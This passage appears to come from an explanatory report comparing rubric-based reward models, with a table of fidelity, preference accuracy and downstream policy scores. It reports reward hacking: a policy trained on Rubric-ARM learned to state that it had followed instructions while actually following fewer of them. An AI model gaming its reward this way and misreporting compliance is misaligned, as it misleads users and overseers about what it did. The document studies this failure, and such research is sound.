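ReVeR's rubric writer first learned from a stronger model's examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever its rubric gave a higher score to the response people preferred. The next table compares both stages with two other rubric-based models. Fidelity is the F1 score for how well the model's requirements match the experts' on RubricBench's instruction-following prompts. The last column shows a language model's average benchmark score after GRPO training on each reward, compared with 53.9 before training.

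| Reward model | Fidelity | Preference accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM 8B | 32.2 | 63.9% | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM 8B | 34.9 | 66.3% | 51.8 |
| ReVeR 4B, before reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 68.1% | 56.6 |
| ReVeR 4B, after reinforcement learning | 38.1 | 69.1% | 57.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised ReVeR's preference accuracy slightly but made its rubrics less like the experts'. A rubric earned no reward when the two responses tied, and hard rules often produce ties. The model therefore wrote more principles, which break ties but tend to be vague. General qualities such as accuracy replaced specific requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. The policy trained using these rubrics was slightly better under GRPO but slightly worse (57.4, compared with 57.9) under DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses.

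Preference accuracy is an especially poor measure of fidelity because general features of good writing predict so many human choices. Chen and colleagues found that simple models given only the surface form of the responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Rubric-ARM predicted preferences better than Rubric-RM, but the policy trained on it became worse at following instructions. On IFEval's strictest measure, the share of prompts for which the policy met every requirement fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general answer quality, rose from 52.9 to 62.0. The policy had learned to say that it had followed the instructions, which it did explicitly in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, compared with one before training. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, training amplified behaviour that earned a high score without doing what the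 instruction asked.

ReVeR's judge can check some requirements by running a short program, and a response can't change the result by claiming to comply. One prompt required the letter p to appear at least 15 times. The program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and ReVeR chose the first in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written the same rule but chose the second response every time. Policies trained on ReVeR rarely claimed compliance, and each did so in at most two responses. The program is a plausible reason, but Liu and Wang's comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because ReVeR also writes different rubrics and scores each response on its own, while Rubric-ARM compares responses in pairs.
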